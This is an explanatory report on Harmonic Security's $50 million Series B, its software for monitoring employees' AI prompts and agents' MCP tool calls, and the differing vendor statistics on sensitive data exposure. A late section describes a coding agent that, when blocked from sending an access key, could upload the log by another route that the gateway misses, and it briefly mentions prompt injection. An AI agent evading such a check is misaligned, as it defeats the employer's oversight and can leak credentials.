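# Harmonic Security's $50 million Series B and the monitoring of employees' AI use

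## What did Harmonic Security announce, and what does it sell?

Harmonic Security is a cybersecurity company with offices in San Francisco and London. It sells software that checks what employees send to AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can warn the sender or block the message if it contains confidential information. On 14 October 2026, it announced a $50 million Series B, a venture round that usually follows Series A and pays for growth. The investment firm Crosspoint Capital Partners led the round, and existing investors took part. The company says it has raised $76 million in total.

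Harmonic said the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it accepted. It plans to spend what it raised on engineering and go-to-market work (mostly sales and marketing) in the United States and the United Kingdom. It has more than 90 staff in the two countries and more than 100 companies as customers. Two distributors, Climb and Distology, have agreed to carry its product.

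The announcement did not name the existing investors, but Zach Sivertson, a managing director at Crosspoint, identified them as Ten Eleven Ventures, N47 and StepStone Group. His statement appears in a report by the trade site DevCuration, which is reprinted in Simplify's *Harmonic Security*, a company profile for job-seekers. Ten Eleven and N47 (then called Next47) had led Harmonic's two earlier rounds. StepStone appears in neither round's announcement.

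In its October announcement, Harmonic claims to cover "millions of employees", up from the hundreds of thousands that Harmonic Security (2026) reported in January 2026, when it introduced a new brand. Yet the published customer count barely changed during the year. Computer Weekly's *Security chiefs ‘too polite’ for startups, says cyber flywheel founder Alastair Paterson* already put it at more than 100 companies in May. The announcement doesn't make clear why the employee figure rose. A few very large customers may have signed up, existing ones may have rolled the software out more widely, or the newer figure may count everyone on the customers' payrolls, whether or not the software runs on their computers.

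Harmonic disclosed neither its valuation nor its revenue. *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools* (Riley, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, and *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on 27 October, give neither figure. DevCuration listed both as undisclosed, along with customer retention. The press does sometimes report start-ups' valuations. Two weeks earlier, it had put Armadin, another AI security start-up, at more than $2.5 billion after a new round (Business Standard, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding*, 2026).

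The $50 million and the customer count are hard to interpret without the missing valuation and revenue figures. A valuation is the price a round puts on the whole company. If Harmonic were worth $250 million after the round, the $50 million would have bought a fifth of it; at $500 million, it would have bought a tenth. Revenue would help explain the customer count, since a bank that pays for every employee and a firm trying the software in one department may each count as one company. The trade site DLP Test took the count as a sign of real adoption rather than early pilots, but it based that conclusion on the announcement itself.

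### What the software does

According to Riley, Harmonic's software inspects whatever an employee sends before it reaches the AI tool, using language models to read it in context and return a verdict within milliseconds. In Harmonic's own example, a developer asking a chatbot why a database query runs slowly should be able to include the schema (the description of the database's tables and columns) but not live credentials (a working username and password for the database). The two kinds of message can look alike, because a schema may include a column called "password" without containing any actual passwords.

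A prompt is the text or file that a person or program sends to an AI tool. Prompts are a new way for information to leave a company, but companies were trying to stop leaks long before chatbots existed, using data loss prevention (DLP) software. DLP software detects sensitive data leaving an organisation and reports or stops it. Older DLP products rely heavily on pattern matching, which uses fixed text rules called regular expressions. A rule for payment cards, for instance, looks for digits in the format of a card number.

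Such a rule is cheap and predictable, and it works well on data with a fixed format. It can also raise a false alarm over an order number of the same length, and it will miss three paragraphs about a planned takeover because confidential prose has no fixed format. Harmonic Security's *DLP for GenAI* blames false alarms for what it calls monitor-only deployments, in which a company runs the software but never lets it block anything. Mark Sutton, the security chief of the investment firm Bain Capital, made a more careful version of this argument in Harmonic's October 2024 funding announcement. He granted that specific types of data are easy to protect, but argued that most sensitive information depends on context, so yes-or-no controls cause more friction than they are worth. Sutton had recently joined the board of Harmonic, which was selling a replacement for those controls.

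That replacement is a set of small language models that Harmonic trains itself. Such models have millions to a few billion parameters and are cheap and fast enough to run on every prompt.

The company's sales material also repeatedly uses the term "shadow AI", which normally means the use of AI tools or accounts at work that the employer has not approved. When Harmonic Security launched in 2023, it broadened the term to cover employees who use AI apps "either with or without company permission" and give up company data in the process. The wider definition makes both the problem and the market bigger, so it helps to check which definition a statistic is based on.

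A personal account is an AI account, free or paid, that the employee holds outside the employer's contract. Even if the company has approved the same chatbot, the company's terms do not cover conversations on a personal account, and its administrators cannot look them up. For example, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offers business customers a Compliance API, an interface through which their security teams can retrieve records of use. Harmonic connects to it and receives activity logs and, for organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan, the content of conversations. Those records do not include an employee's use of a personal Claude account, even on the same laptop.

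Harmonic also cites personal accounts in its argument against simply banning AI. In *Total Visibility & Control*, the company warns that staff who lose access at work will turn to their own devices and accounts. It adds that a complete ban would disrupt core business functions because AI is now built into ordinary approved products such as Salesforce. Harmonic has a commercial interest in making this argument, since it sells an alternative to banning, but its point about built-in AI is hard to dispute.

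Harmonic's checks originally ran only in the web browser. Over the past year, the company has extended them to desktop AI applications and to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems. An agent can send a customer file to an outside service without an employee typing or pasting it, so a product that monitored only chat windows would miss a growing share of the traffic.

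Harmonic also sells Usage Intelligence, which uses the same models as its blocking software to sort AI use by task, so that managers can see which uses are useful. Alastair Paterson, Harmonic's chief executive, says every board he talks to asks how to reduce the risk of AI and whether it is getting any value from it. Usage Intelligence addresses the second question. Managers can also see which individual employees have found a faster way to do their jobs, so a customer that buys the software to stop leaks also gets a fairly detailed record of how its people work.

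### From Digital Shadows to "workforce AI security"

Paterson previously co-founded Digital Shadows, a threat intelligence company, in 2011 and ran it as chief executive. Its work included monitoring for risks to clients outside their own networks. On 1 June 2022 ReliaQuest (2022), an American security company, announced an agreement to buy Digital Shadows for $160 million, and the sale closed that July. Digital Shadows had raised around $58 million by then, according to The Stack's *ReliaQuest snaps up UK based Digital Shadows for 160m*, so Harmonic has already raised more.

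Bryan Woolgar-O'Neil, Harmonic's other founder, was chief technology officer of Digital Shadows and developed SearchLight, its main product. ReliaQuest credited Paterson and James Chappell with building Digital Shadows, which Woolgar-O'Neil did not co-found.

Before starting Harmonic, Paterson interviewed nearly 50 chief information security officers about the problems AI was causing them. He told Computer Weekly that he kept his plans to himself until the end of each call, and that he was looking for people keen enough to help test an early version. Harmonic Security's *New beginnings* (2025), his 2023 launch post now shown with a later date, gives two reasons for starting another company so soon. At Digital Shadows he had seen clients' customer data, code and strategy papers leak onto the internet every day, and had concluded that existing data protection had failed. Generative AI had then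 renewed security teams' interest in the subject. He wrote that Harmonic's technology could deal with any kind of data leak, but that the company would start with AI because customers kept bringing it up.

Start-ups like this one raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time. A seed round pays for building the first product and a Series A for taking it to market. By the Series B, in Simplify's description, a company has typically proved its business model and wants to expand quickly. One investor usually leads a round, which means negotiating the terms and often putting in the largest sum. Harmonic has announced three rounds:

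| Announced | Round | Lead investor | Total funding stated | Staff stated | How Harmonic described its business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Seed, $7 million | Ten Eleven Ventures | $7 million | none given | Helping organisations use generative AI safely |
| October 2024 | Series A, $17.5 million | Next47 | More than $26 million | 30 | "Zero-touch data protection" |
| October 2026 | Series B, $50 million | Crosspoint Capital Partners | $76 million | More than 90 | "Workforce AI security" |

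Two of the seed investors, Ten Eleven and Storm Ventures, already knew the founders from backing Digital Shadows. Another 14 private investors joined them, including a former security chief of the New York Stock Exchange. At that point Harmonic offered largely an inventory of which AI apps a company's staff were using, out of more than 8,000 then on the market, and how risky each one was. The data-protection product followed in July 2024. By that October it had customers in double figures and, in the company's words, thousands of employees using it.

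Older DLP requires somebody to label the company's documents by sensitivity, then write and maintain the rules. Harmonic's "zero-touch" promise to security teams was that pre-trained models would make this work unnecessary. In 2024, Paterson spoke of redefining the entire category of data protection, whose weaknesses he said AI had exposed.

Since then the company has focused on AI and expanded what its product does. In October 2025 it launched MCP Gateway, a program that intercepts traffic in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. This extended Harmonic's monitoring from what people type to what AI agents do. In January 2026 the company rebranded and presented the product as a "control layer" for work. Immersive Labs' *Harmonic Security*, a product page on another security company's site, still uses the label "AI Governance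 and Control", while the tagline in Harmonic Security's *Brand kit* is now "ai security for the workforce".

Some of this is ordinary marketing, and the newest label is closer to the 2023 launch pitch than to the 2024 one. But the buyer has changed too. Security departments buy data protection, but if a product also reports whether AI is worth its cost, whoever is rolling AI out can pay for it from their own budget.

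### The unexplained $1.5 million

Harmonic's published funding figures differ by $1.5 million. Subtracting the Series B from the total leaves $26 million for earlier funding, but the seed round and Series A, as announced, add up to $24.5 million.

The $1.5 million difference predates the Series B. In October 2024, the company announced a total of more than $26 million, but the rounds it mentioned, $17.5 million and $7 million, add up to $24.5 million. Trade reporters repeated the total without comment. Naraine added in *Harmonic Raises $17.5M to Defend Against AI Data Harvesting* that Ten Eleven had increased its stake, but any shares it bought in the Series A would already be counted in the $17.5 million. Simplify's total of $74.5 million is the sum of the three announced rounds.

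Harmonic doesn't explain the difference in any of its funding announcements. The best clue is a table in Nasdaq Private Market's *Harmonic Security Stock*, a page for people who trade shares in unlisted companies. The table lists a seed investment of $6 million in September 2023 and two more on 3 January 2024, of $2 million and $271,000. Together these come to about $8.3 million, compared with the $7 million seed round that Harmonic announced. Adding the full Series A brings the total to roughly $25.8 million. The table also appears to round down, since it shows the Series A as $17 million, and correcting for that could easily bring the total above $26 million. Investors probably added to the seed round some months after the launch, without a press release from the company.

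Clay's *How Much Did Harmonic Security Raise?* (2025) lists a further seed investment in May 2024 from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for the American intelligence and defence communities, but gives no amount. Nasdaq Private Market does not include In-Q-Tel among Harmonic's major investors. Clay's page also wrongly names Claroty and Sysdig as investors in Harmonic, when they are companies in which Next47 had invested. An In-Q-Tel stake could indicate government demand, but this evidence does not confirm that In-Q-Tel invested.

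## How much sensitive data do employees send to AI tools?

Harmonic Security's software found 2.6 sensitive-data exposures for every 100 prompts and files that employees sent to AI tools in 2025. The company's largest study, *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026), reports 579,113 exposures in 22,458,240 prompts and uploads from the whole year. An exposure means that the software detected sensitive data in a prompt or file, not that an outsider saw the data or that the employer lost anything.

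Figures from other security companies imply rates from about 1% to almost 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each company counts. All of these companies sell software that detects or blocks exposures, so a high number helps their sales.

### Harmonic's four studies

The earliest study, from January 2025, covered the last three months of 2024. Harmonic classed 8.5% of prompts, or about one in twelve, as potentially risky. THE Journal's article on the study, *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data*, rounds the figure up in its title and gives no sample size.

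Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025), published in July, found sensitive data in 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files in a sample from April to June. For the next quarter, Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* reported sensitive data in 26.4% of files but gave no figure for prompts. The full-year study came out in January 2026.

| Period | Sample | AI tools covered | Sensitive data found |
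|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Not stated | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity | 8.5% of prompts |
| April to June 2025 | 1 million prompts and 20,000 files | More than 300 | 4.37% of prompts, 22% of files |
| July to September 2025 | More than 3 million prompts and files | 300 | 26.4% of files |
| January to December 2025 | 22,458,240 prompts and files | 665 | 2.6 exposures per 100 prompts and files |

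For the 2025 studies, Harmonic collected data from the web browsers of its customers' employees. Its software classified the prompts inside each customer's own systems and produced anonymised counts for the research. This method misses anything employees send through mobile apps and anything that programs send directly to an AI company's servers.

The data also covers only companies that already use Harmonic. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* inferred that exposure elsewhere could be higher, since other companies may take less care. It could also be lower, because companies with a lot of confidential material have the most reason to buy such software. Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, was one of six tools that together received 92.6% of the exposures in 2025, so Harmonic's customers probably include many law firms or large legal departments.

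It is unclear how much of the data reached the AI tools. In Harmonic Security's *22% of All Files and 4.37% of Prompts Submitted to GenAI tools*, the press release for the April to June study, Paterson said that the sensitive data never left Harmonic's customers because "it was prevented from doing so". The study's claim is narrower, that no customer's confidential content left its systems for the research, and it describes the same data as "leaking into GenAI tools at scale". The 43,700 flagged prompts may therefore include some that the software blocked, some that employees sent after a warning and some that nobody tried to stop, but Harmonic gives no breakdown.

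### Why did the share of prompts fall?

The reported rate fell from 8.5% to 4.37% and then to 2.6% over successive studies. Changes in what Harmonic measured could account for much of the decline, though employees may also have become more careful.

The overall exposure rate depends heavily on the mix of tools. Translation tools such as DeepL accounted for 4.1 million of the prompts in 2025 but only 10,541 exposures. Design tools such as Canva accounted for another 2.1 million prompts and 1,358 exposures. Without these two groups, 567,214 exposures remain in about 16.3 million prompts and files, a rate of 3.5%. Including these tools can therefore lower the overall rate by almost a percentage point even if employees don't change what they type into chatbots. Harmonic has not published how much translation and design traffic its earlier samples contained, so outsiders cannot tell how much of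 the fall in the rate comes from a change in the mix of tools.

The earlier studies also used a different unit. They give the share of prompts that contained sensitive data, while the full-year study counts "instances", and one prompt or file may contain several. Harmonic seems to have counted this way before, because files made up about 9% of the flagged items in its April to June sample (4,400 out of 48,100) but 13.9% of what the company called exposure events. If some prompts in the 2025 data were also counted more than once, fewer than 2.6% of all prompts in that data contained anything sensitive.

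The biggest change is in the kinds of data. Multiplying each study's overall rate by its published split gives the number of exposures of each kind:

| Kind of data | Late 2024, per 1,000 prompts | 2025, per 1,000 prompts and files |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, business and financial | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 5 | 8 |
| Everything else | 68 | 4 |

The entire decline comes from the "everything else" row, which in 2024 was mostly customer data (45.8% of the sensitive prompts) and employee data (26.8%). The other two rows rose slightly. A change in Harmonic's definitions or detectors, perhaps along with new customers in different industries, is a more likely explanation than a change in what employees send. They are unlikely to have almost stopped sending customer and staff records within a year while still sending contracts, forecasts and code. By July to September 2025, personal and employee data already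 made up only 15% of exposures.

Harmonic's figures for Chinese AI tools are even harder to reconcile. The company counted 925,519 prompts to such tools in 2025, with 6,610 exposures, or fewer than one per 100 prompts. For the first half of 2026, Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) reports only 26,530 prompts and 1,510 files from 79 organisations. Yet the seven largest categories of sensitive data total 17,097 instances, or about 61 per 100 prompts and files. Harmonic presented the new numbers as growth by comparing them with 535 incidents in a smaller study from July 2025, and did not mention the 925,519 prompts. It evidently covered different customers or counted different things in the two larger datasets.

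So these figures do not show a trend in prompts. The share of files containing sensitive data rose from 22% to 26.4%, which is a better comparison because it covers consecutive quarters and a similar number of tools, but Harmonic did not say how many files the 26.4% is based on.

### Which data, tools and accounts?

The full-year study better shows what employees send. Code was the largest type, at 26.5% of exposures, followed by "legal discourse" (22.3%), material about mergers and acquisitions (12.6%), financial projections (7.8%) and investment portfolios (5.5%). Passwords, access keys and similar credentials accounted for 5,903 instances, about 1% of the total, though one working key can do more damage than many snippets of code.

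Some of this is probably harmless. Harmonic Security acknowledges that a short piece of code "may be routine" and advises customers to separate public legal research from confidential cases. The count of 153,539 instances of code does not separate trade secrets from a few lines that any programmer might have written.

The number of exposures also doesn't show their size, because a sentence about one customer and a spreadsheet with 10,000 customers may each count once. Files therefore matter more than their number suggests. From April to June 2025, files were the source of 79.7% of the exposures of stored credit card details and 75.3% of those involving customer profiles.

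ChatGPT accounted for 71.2% of all exposures in 2025, mainly because people use it so much. About 3% of prompts to writing and coding assistants contained sensitive data, compared with 0.3% for translation tools and 0.06% for design tools. Exposures through translation tools were often serious. A third of the sensitive data Harmonic found there was legal text and a fifth concerned mergers and acquisitions, presumably because staff in international companies need to read contracts in other languages.

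Free personal accounts received 98,034 exposures, or 16.9% of the total. This is a minimum, because Harmonic identified the type of account for only five AI providers. The remaining 83% went through company accounts, paid personal accounts or tools for which Harmonic did not track the account type. The share going to free personal accounts from July to September was 12%.

Harmonic's equivalent figure for the free version of ChatGPT in April to June was 26.3%, but sources differ on what this is a share of. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* describes it as a share of all sensitive prompts. The press release describes it as a share of those sent to ChatGPT, which would mean the free version received about 19% of all sensitive prompts.

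### What do other companies count?

Netskope, which sells cloud security software, counts violations of its customers' own data rules. In its Cloud and Threat Report for 2026, which covers October 2024 to October 2025, the average organisation sent 18,000 prompts a month to AI apps and detected 223 violations. The resulting rate of 1.2% is unreliable because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI apps, so they record no violations however much their staff send. The two averages also appear to be medians, which may come from different organisations.

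Netskope found that violations had doubled in a year while prompts had risen sixfold, and concluded that companies were missing a growing amount of sensitive data. The same numbers could also mean that most of the additional prompts were harmless. Netskope calls the 223 violations "attempts" in its press release, which Electronics Era published, so it is unclear how many succeeded.

*ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), from Zscaler, another cloud security company, attributes 410 million violations to ChatGPT alone. Zscaler counts a violation when sensitive data is about to leave through an AI app and "is stopped by policy", so these are cases in which the data did not get through, although Infosecurity Magazine covered the figure under the heading "Employees Putting Sensitive Data in ChatGPT". The most common type was "name leakage", and a rule that reacts to people's names will catch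 plenty of harmless messages.

Zscaler's figures cannot be used to calculate a rate per prompt either. It recorded 989.3 billion AI "transactions" in 2025, but a transaction is a unit of network traffic, and a single prompt may produce several. Grammarly, which checks text as people write, generated 327 billion transactions, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT, but was not among the ten apps with the most violations. Zscaler's transaction count also covers the full year, while its violation count covers only June to December.

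LayerX makes software that monitors AI use in the browser. Its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found that 6.48% of employees' AI conversations contained sensitive data, mostly personal details such as names and email addresses. Conversations averaged about five prompts, so if each sensitive conversation had only one sensitive prompt, the rate per prompt would be about 1.3%, well below Harmonic's. The rate would be higher if some conversations had more than one. LayerX doesn't give the number of sensitive prompts or its sample size.

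Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) used data from LayerX, which Akamai had recently bought, so its overlap with some of these findings is not independent confirmation. LayerX's figures also differ between uploaded files and pasted text. According to People Matters' account of LayerX's 2025 report, 40% of uploaded files contained personal or payment card data, and 22% of pasted text contained regulated material.

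Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) gives the highest rate, classing 39.7% of interactions with AI tools as sensitive. Cyberhaven, which also sells data protection, studied 222 companies and counted whatever each company's own rules marked as sensitive. It excluded customers that mark all their data as sensitive, but one that marks nearly all of it would still raise the average. The interactions include copying and pasting as well as prompts. The gap between 39.7% and Harmonic's 2.6% is weak evidence of how employees behave, because the two companies define "sensitive" differently.

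The figures on personal accounts conflict in similar ways. Netskope found that 47% of people using AI at work used personal AI apps, while LayerX found that 47% of conversations went through personal identities. The numbers match by coincidence, since Netskope counted people and LayerX counted conversations. For ChatGPT, LayerX put the personal share at 62% of conversations, and Cyberhaven put it at 32% of usage. Netskope also found that the share of users with personal apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

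### Surveys and independent evidence

Survey figures are self-reported rather than measured. In September 2026, BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, commissioned a survey from the polling company Sapio Research. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reported that nearly half of the 400 British and American security managers surveyed said sensitive information at their organisation had been exposed through AI. Of those, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

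That result seems too low to fit the monitoring data. At even one exposure per 1,000 prompts, Netskope's average organisation would have 18 a month, so almost every company should have had some. The managers must either have meant something more serious than a detector's alert or not have known what their staff were sending. Fewer than half could produce a record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. The survey also does not show when the incidents took place or whether any of the information became public.

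There is little evidence from organisations with nothing to sell. The closest is a survey of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and CybSafe, a company that sells software for changing employees' security habits. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools, and 58% of AI users had received no training on the risks. This supports the claim that the practice is common, but the survey measures the share of people who do it rather than the share of prompts that contain sensitive data, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily.

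Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports another survey, in which three-quarters of employees who used unapproved AI tools admitted to sharing "possibly sensitive" information with them. More than half of those employees said their direct managers knew about and supported their use of the tools.

*Enterprise Use of Generative AI Tools Raises Data Security Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents on the OECD's website, is an AI-written summary of research by Harmonic and Netskope and contains no new measurements. Its place there can make it look like official confirmation of the vendors' findings, but it carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's views.

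### From exposure to harm

The type of account an employee uses partly determines what happens to sensitive data after it is sent. Employers can't see into personal accounts. These accounts are also often free, which can mean that the AI company trains its models on what users type, as Harmonic's Michael Marriott told SC Media. THE Journal also noted that many free services explicitly reserve the right to do so. LayerX treats training on data from personal licences as a certainty, but cites no AI company's terms. Whether the data is used for training depends on the service and on whether the user has opted out.

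A competitor could learn a secret through AI training only if the AI company included the conversation in its training data, the model memorised the passage, and someone got the model to reproduce it. Stored chats are a more ordinary risk. Personal accounts often keep their chat history, so an employee who changes jobs may take the former employer's contracts with them, and anyone who breaks into the account can read them. An enterprise contract gives the employer more control over these risks, but the data still goes to an outside company.

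Many of the exposures in Harmonic's studies happened under such contracts. In the April to June study's ChatGPT breakdown, 47.8% of the sensitive prompts and files went through the Enterprise version. Harmonic Security writes that approved legal data in Harvey "could be fine". A lawyer who uploads a contract to Harvey under the firm's licence may be using it as the firm intended, but the upload can still count as an exposure.

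Documented losses are much rarer than exposures. In the best-known incident, in 2023, Samsung employees put confidential material, including source code, into ChatGPT. Samsung then restricted the use of such tools, and *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* still cites the case as a reason for corporate bans. The incident shows that a company can lose control of valuable code without being hacked, but people usually cite it as an example of exposure, not of measured loss.

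In early 2026, news outlets reported a newer case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the American body that advises others on keeping data safe. They said a government official had put internal agency documents into the public version of ChatGPT. Akamai describes the documents as sensitive but not classified, attributes the incident to routine work rather than an attack, and mentions no damage.

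The most widely cited estimates of financial harm come from IBM, which sells security products and publishes an annual study of data breaches with the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to examine shadow AI, and put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a summary of it, attributes an extra $670,000, about 15% of that average, to high levels of shadow AI.

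In the 2026 edition, the average cost rose to $4.99 million, and the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. IBM (2026) gave more prominence to its finding that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". That term refers to attackers' use of AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, not to what employees type into chatbots.

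All 602 organisations in the study had already suffered a breach. Without unbreached companies for comparison, the 43% figure does not measure how often shadow AI causes one. If personal AI accounts are as common as Netskope's data suggest, investigators would find shadow AI at many breached companies even where it played no part.

The $670,000 figure has a similar problem. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that security teams use IBM's study to justify their budgets, and this figure suits that purpose. But a company that keeps poor track of its software in general would probably have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches, so getting rid of the shadow AI might save it much less than $670,000.

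## Where does the software inspect AI use, and what can it stop?

Harmonic's software can block sensitive data in web browsers, in a few desktop apps on Windows, and in the requests that AI agents send to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Almost everywhere else, it can only report what happened. If a phone or home computer doesn't have the software installed, Harmonic can monitor only activity that goes through certain company accounts.

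Most of the public evidence comes from Harmonic's product pages and contracts, which describe what the software is designed to do but give little indication of how reliably it works.

### From the employee's screen to a verdict

Suppose an analyst pastes a draft memo about a planned takeover into ChatGPT in Chrome on a work laptop. Harmonic's browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser, checks the memo before the browser sends it. Checking content at this point, while the software can still stop it, is called inline inspection.

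Small language models then classify the data in the text. According to Harmonic Security's product page, *Harmonic Command*, this takes less than 200 milliseconds. The software next checks the employer's policy, which can depend on the tool, the account, the kind of data, the user and the action. For example, it might allow the memo without a warning on the company's ChatGPT account but block it on the analyst's free one.

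The mildest response is to let the prompt through and log it so that only the security team knows. A warning tells the employee about the risk, and coaching adds a safer way to do the task, such as removing names or switching to the company's account. The strictest response is to block the prompt. Harmonic Security also offers to redact patient details for healthcare customers. In its *Harmonic Guide*, the company promises that employees will see exactly what the software flagged and why, in wording that the employer can change.

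Employers have to write these policies, and one customer called the policy builder "slightly complex for new admins" in an August 2026 review on Harmonic's AWS Marketplace listing.

Harmonic says many organisations begin with warnings and logging, then add blocking for clear-cut cases. During that first phase, a company can inspect every prompt inline and still let all the sensitive ones through. This resembles the monitor-only deployments that Harmonic criticises in older DLP products, except that employees get a warning.

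### The points of inspection

What the software can do depends on where the person or agent is working. OpenTelemetry, mentioned in the table, is an open standard that programs use to report their own activity.

| Point of inspection | What it sees | Where it works | Can it stop content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Prompts and files sent to web AI tools, including from personal accounts | Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and several related browsers | Yes |
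| Endpoint agent: prompt controls | Prompts in supported apps, including Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Copilot in Teams | Windows | Yes |
| Endpoint agent: discovery | Which AI apps, coding tools, local models and model providers are in use | Windows, macOS, Linux | No |
| OpenTelemetry | Prompts that compatible apps report | Depends on the app | No, alerts only |
| Local MCP Gateway | Agents' calls to tools | Windows, macOS, Linux | Yes, where supported |
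| Web connectors | Agents' calls through supported connectors | Claude and ChatGPT | Yes, where supported |
| Claude Compliance API | Conversations on Claude Enterprise; only activity events on Claude Platform | Any device with a company account | No |

### The browser extension

The extension covers more than 1,000 web AI tools. It also reads prompts employees enter into AI features in other products, such as Canva and Google Translate. Its biggest advantage over an AI company's own logs is that it works on personal accounts, because it reads each prompt before the AI company receives it.

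Employers install Harmonic's browser extension through the software they use to manage staff computers, such as Microsoft Intune or Jamf. Network security products from companies such as Zscaler and Netskope can instead route employees' traffic through a proxy, a server that inspects it on the way to the internet. Harmonic doesn't need a proxy, but its extension has to be running in the browser the employee uses.

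Harmonic sometimes overstates this difference. Its endpoint product page lists the Claude desktop app and Cursor, an AI code editor, among things that network products miss because they do "not cross the network". Both normally send prompts to cloud models, so their traffic does cross the network. *Harmonic Command* makes the more defensible claim that network inspection alone cannot consistently detect such activity.

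### Desktop apps, coding tools and direct calls to models

An endpoint agent is a program that runs on a work computer and monitors activity there. Despite the name, it is not an AI agent. Harmonic's version looks for desktop AI apps, code editors, command-line tools and models that run on the computer itself. It also detects scripts that call an AI company's models directly, and identifies the program and user behind each call.

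This is useful with a tool like Cursor, which can use models from several companies. The security team can see whether a developer's code is going to OpenAI, to the Chinese company DeepSeek or to a model the employer hosts.

The agent can find AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux, but Harmonic Security's *Endpoint AI security for desktop apps, IDEs and local models* lists warnings, coaching and blocks only for supported Windows apps. The macOS version lacks these controls.

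For other apps, Harmonic relies on reports sent through OpenTelemetry. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can both send them. Harmonic can find sensitive data in these reports and raise an alert, but the app doesn't wait for Harmonic's approval before sending the prompt to the model.

The software may therefore block a developer who pastes a working password into the Claude app on Windows, but it would not block the same action on a Mac, where the security team would at best find out later. Companies whose developers mostly use Macs are most at risk from this gap.

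Harmonic Security's *AI Has Gone Beyond the Browser, So Has Harmonic* claims that the company can see any interaction with an AI model on a managed computer. "See" can mean as little as knowing that Cursor contacted a model, without being able to read the prompt. *Harmonic Command* is more careful, and advises buyers to check whether Harmonic can discover the app, see the prompt or enforce rules for each of their uses.

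Discovery may be enough for models that run entirely on the laptop. An employee who gives a contract to a model in Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, has not sent the contract to an outside company.

### What the MCP Gateway adds

Much of the data an agent handles never appears in a typed prompt. Harmonic Security's *The business wants Claude* gives the example of an employee who asks about the company's third-quarter sales pipeline. The question contains nothing confidential, but Claude then fetches the figures through an MCP connection, and the browser extension has no pasted text to check.

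In MCP, the AI application, called the client, connects to each tool or data source through a server. To use a tool, the client sends a call containing the tool's name and the information the tool needs, such as the text of a message to post. Harmonic's MCP Gateway runs on the employee's computer and intercepts these calls. It checks each one against the employer's policy, allows or blocks it, and records the result. Harmonic Security says the gateway can also stop sensitive information from reaching an unauthorised agent, so its checks aren't limited to data leaving the company.

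The policies cover actions as well as data. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI agent security* gives the examples of letting an agent read a code repository but not delete anything, and query a database but not change it. Ordinary data loss prevention would not help much in these cases, because an agent can cause serious damage by wiping a customer database without leaking any records.

When Harmonic Security (2025) launched the gateway, Woolgar-O'Neil also warned about rogue servers that steal credentials and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company can limit the damage by restricting which servers and tools its agents may use, even if the gateway doesn't recognise an attack.

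### An agent tries to send an access key

Harmonic uses access keys to illustrate how the gateway responds to an agent. An access key is a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service. In the example, a coding agent is investigating a failed upload to a company's cloud storage. It opens a log file that happens to contain a live key, then tries to send the log to an outside supplier's ticket system.

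The agent's call goes to the gateway first. If Harmonic's models recognise the string as a live key and the employer's policy forbids sending credentials to that tool, the gateway blocks the call and returns a message that it contained an access key. The agent can then remove the key and try again. The second call goes through, and the security team has a record of both.

The key never reaches the supplier, but it may already have reached the AI company. If the agent uses a model in the cloud, that model had to read the log before the agent could write the ticket, so the security team may still want to replace the key. The gateway could have intervened earlier only if the agent had opened the file through MCP, and coding agents can often read files directly from the computer.

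The agent also does not have to act on the explanation that Harmonic sends. Harmonic expects it to look for a safe alternative, but it could try another way to finish its task, such as running a command that uploads the log directly. The gateway reads MCP traffic, so it would probably miss that command. Harmonic does not say on its product pages how often agents correct themselves after a refusal.

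Harmonic presents this feedback as a way to resolve problems without involving the security team. That saves work when an agent includes a customer's name by mistake, but if the agent includes a live key, the team would probably want to know why it could read the key.

### Agents in the cloud and the providers' logs

A gateway on a laptop cannot inspect an agent that runs on an AI company's servers. Codex, for instance, can run code in OpenAI's cloud. Harmonic Security's newsletter *The Frequency* (2026) describes another example, Claude Tag, a Claude agent that works in a company's Slack channels. Several employees can give it instructions, and it can schedule work for times when none of them is at a computer.

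Harmonic can reach some of this activity through web connectors. The company says a customer's administrators can add them to Claude and ChatGPT in seconds. When an agent calls a tool through a supported connector, Harmonic can check the call and block it. This does not give Harmonic control over everything else the agent does in the cloud, such as running code or working on a file someone has already uploaded.

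Harmonic can also retrieve records of Claude use through the Compliance API. These include conversations from any device logged in to the company's Claude Enterprise account, even an employee's own phone that has neither the browser extension nor the endpoint agent.

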